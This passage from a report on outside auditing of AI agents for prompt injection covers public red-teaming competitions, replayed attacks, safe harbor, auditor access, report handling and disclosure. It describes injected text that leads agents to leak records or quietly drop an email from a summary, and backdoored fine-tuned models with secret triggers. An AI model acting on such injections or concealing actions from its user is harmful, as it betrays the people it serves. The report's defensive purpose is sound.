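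Outsiders can usually test only the finished product, so when an attack fails, they can't tell whether the model resisted it or a filter removed it. The difference matters if the company later changes the filter, or if another company builds on the same model without one.

### Two public competitions

Gray Swan AI, a company that sells AI security testing, has run two large competitions in which members of the public attacked agents for prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes the second, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the others.

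| | 2025 challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Held | March 8 to April 6, 2025 | Three weeks in late 2025 |
| Models attacked | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Contestants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per success | About $2.80 | About $4.60 |
| Prize money per contestant | About $86 | About $86 |

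The sponsors of the 2025 challenge included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Contestants tried to make agents break their own rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. They could talk to the agent directly or plant text for it to read. AI systems judged the attempts first, and experts from the British and American government institutes could hear appeals.

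Contestants repeatedly got every model to break its rules. Planted text succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct conversation. Both rates are higher than the overall success rate of 3.4% per attempt, presumably because one session can include several attempts.

Attackers in the Arena could only plant text, and they had to keep the attack hidden from the user. In one scenario, the attack succeeded only if the agent marked an email about a contract deadline as read and then left it out of its summary to the user. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model judged whether the agent's answer revealed the attack. Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the results, while Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37.

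The prize money per success is about what an automated search costs on a weak model, but it excludes the cost of the organizers' staff and most of the value of the contestants' time. Skill was also unevenly spread among contestants. The organizers found five attack templates that worked in several scenarios with small changes, and in four of the five cases a single contestant had written every version.

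These competitions were only partly independent of the companies they tested. Anthropic proposed the Arena, several developers helped design the scenarios, and Anthropic's models were the most resistant. The organizers gave each contestant random names for the models, which makes bias by contestants unlikely. They also asked companies to turn off their filters, so the results describe the models rather than the companies' products.

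Gray Swan has repeated the Arena several times since, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection, which develops Beam, is also sponsoring a three-week public bug bounty with other developers. The bounty covers production agents, including the software around the model, so it should give a better picture of what customers use.

### Why old attacks rarely work on new models

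After the first Arena, the organizers replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks. About 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5, and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition. By fall 2026, less than 1% of the Arena's attacks worked on recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

Nobody has measured how much each possible cause contributed to this drop. One possible cause is that developers have made their models more resistant in general, as the result for Gemini 3 Pro suggests. Another is that the organizers give each developer the attacks on its own models. The developer can train on them, so its next model may resist those attacks better than new ones.

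The mix of attacks also matters, because a collection made up mostly of attacks on weak models is a poor test of a strong one. Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks came from successes against Opus 4.5. Those attacks worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks that had succeeded against the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. If all 44 still worked on a new model and the rest failed, the overall success rate would be only 1.6%.

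Replayed attacks also can't adapt, unlike Google DeepMind's swarm, which still succeeded in about a third of its scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon. Replaying known attacks is the cheapest audit an outsider can run, but it now reveals very little about the newest models.

### Permission to test

An outside audit looks like an attack to the company running the model, because both consist of repeated attempts to make the model misbehave. The company may ban the auditor's account or sue the auditor for breaking its terms of service.

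*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asked AI companies to promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and not to suspend their accounts. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing or closing an account. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug-bounty programs, published a standard safe-harbor promise for AI testing that companies can adopt.

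Agents complicate such promises because several companies may be involved. In the Cline case, Anthropic supplied the model, Cline set up the agent, and GitHub hosted it. A promise from Anthropic would not have bound the other two. Khan avoided the problem only because Cline's setup was public enough to copy.

Contestants in a competition have permission to attack a limited set of targets for a limited time, which is enough to find weaknesses in the agents that companies choose to enter.

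### What an auditor can see

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can examine a model's internal workings, training data and documentation can find problems they would miss by only questioning it from outside. Egler and colleagues' fine-tuning audits suggest how much this access can matter. The table shows the share of harmful cases the auditor caught at a 1% false-alarm rate.

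| What the auditor could do | Harmful cases caught |
|---|---|
| Question the models | 1.4% |
| Read the training data | 23.1% |
| Do both | 20.3% |
| Do both and use all the other tools | 56.2% |

The auditor that could only question the models caught almost nothing, because many of these models behave normally until they receive a secret code or phrase. The training data often contains a clue to it. Prompt injection is a different problem, so the percentages won't apply to agents.

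Access to a model's reasoning helps an attacker find injections, however. When Google DeepMind let Gemini 3.8 Flash read Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning while attacking it, the share of scenarios in which Argon resisted fell from 100% to 92%. Most AI companies hide the raw reasoning from users, and an auditor with only ordinary access would have reported no weakness in Argon.

Companies have reasons to refuse such access, including the risk that someone steals the model or leaks its weaknesses. They could instead limit access to a few vetted auditors under supervision. The Arena's organizers already treat attack data similarly, sharing the full set with the British and American government institutes.

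### Who has to read the reports?

Even a correct report may achieve nothing, since companies often have no duty to answer it. Cline, for example, didn't act on Khan's report until Khan published it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for standard report forms, disclosure programs at AI companies, and a center that passes each report to everyone affected. Such a center would be useful for prompt injection because attacks on strong models often work on others. A report about Opus 4.5 might have been relevant to a dozen other models.

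Companies also have a good reason to be wary of outsiders' reports. Suppose someone's software sends 1,000 reports at 10 cents each, and 2% describe real flaws. If a person earning $50 an hour needs 30 minutes to check each one, the sender has spent $100 and the company $25,000, or $1,250 per real flaw. A small company or a volunteer maintainer might reasonably stop reading such reports.

False alarms create a lot of work even when audits are cheap and done honestly. If 1 fine-tuning job in 1,000 is harmful, an auditor would need to run Egler and colleagues' $1 audit about 4,900 times to catch one. Those audits would cost $4,900, and the auditor would also have to dismiss about 49 false alarms.

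The company could automate much of this work if every report included a test that its software could run. The software could replay each attack ten times before a person looked at the report. At 5 cents a run, that would cost $500 for the 1,000 reports. If only the 20 real flaws passed, having people review them would cost another $500, so the total would fall from $25,000 to about $1,000.

The company should replay each attack more than once, because real attacks don't work every time. In the Arena, attacks on the Claude and GPT models succeeded again in at least half of the replays on the same model. A single try could miss such an attack up to half the time, while ten independent tries would miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if an attack works only 5% of the time, ten tries would miss it 60% of the time, and the company would need 59 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it work. A useful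 report therefore includes how many times the auditor tried the attack and how often it succeeded.

Yang and colleagues' tool does some of this sorting itself. When it scans servers, it separates flaws it has verified from those it infers from a version number or weaker evidence. When it attacks agents, it can use planted secrets that would appear in the output only if the agent leaked them. Reports with this kind of evidence are much faster to check than a language model's opinion that an answer looks suspicious.

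### Should auditors publish their attacks?

Publishing an attack lets others confirm that it works and train models to resist it, as with SecPO's attack set. But it also helps attackers. The Cline intruder, for example, used Khan's test text.

How much a published attack helps attackers depends on what it would cost them to find it independently. For a weak model, that may be less than a dollar, so publishing another injection changes little. For a strong model, it may be hundreds of dollars, which a published attack saves every attacker.

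Delayed disclosure gives the developer time to respond first. It suits hosted models best, since the provider can update them for everyone at once. With an open model, even a long delay may not protect people who keep using the old version.

The Arena's organizers published 95 attacks that worked on the open model Qwen3 VL but on none of the closed models. This protects the closed models' customers but leaves Qwen's users exposed. Independent researchers can make good use of the attacks, though, because anyone can study or harden Qwen.

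The organizers also published the test software and scenarios but withheld most of the attacks. That was enough for Damianakis and Psounis to run AutoPI on all 41 scenarios, and its broad search broke 14 of them on the open model Qwen3.6-35B. Outsiders can therefore run a new test without seeing anyone else's attacks, but to check the competition's own results, they must ask the organizers to run the full attack set for them.

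### Exposing, comparing and certifying

An auditor needs only one reproducible attack to expose a weakness, and can choose the easiest scenario, use any tool and stop at the first success. Low prices help most with this kind of audit, and even a small team can embarrass a large company.

To compare products, the auditor has to give each one the same scenarios, attacker and number of attempts, with its normal protections on. Keeping these conditions equal is difficult. In the Arena, most models ran without extended reasoning, but a few ran with it. In later replays on Kimi K2, 35% of attacks worked without reasoning and 30% with it, so this setting alone could change a close ranking.

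Comparing products also takes more scenarios than a cheap test usually includes. If an auditor breaks 6 of 97 scenarios on one product and 12 of 97 on another, the difference could easily be due to chance. Reliably detecting a difference between true success rates of 6% and 12% would take about 350 scenarios per product. At 133 attempts per scenario and 10 cents per attempt, that would cost about $4,700 per product. A consumer group or a large customer could afford that, although the ranking would apply only to the attacks tested.

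Certification is much harder, because a clean result needs far more attempts and can't rule out untested kinds of attack. A company can also change a hosted model or its filters at any time without telling anyone, which is why Damianakis and Psounis recorded model versions and dates. For a certificate to stay valid, the company would have to report every change and allow new tests, so the auditor would depend on the cooperation of the company it was auditing.
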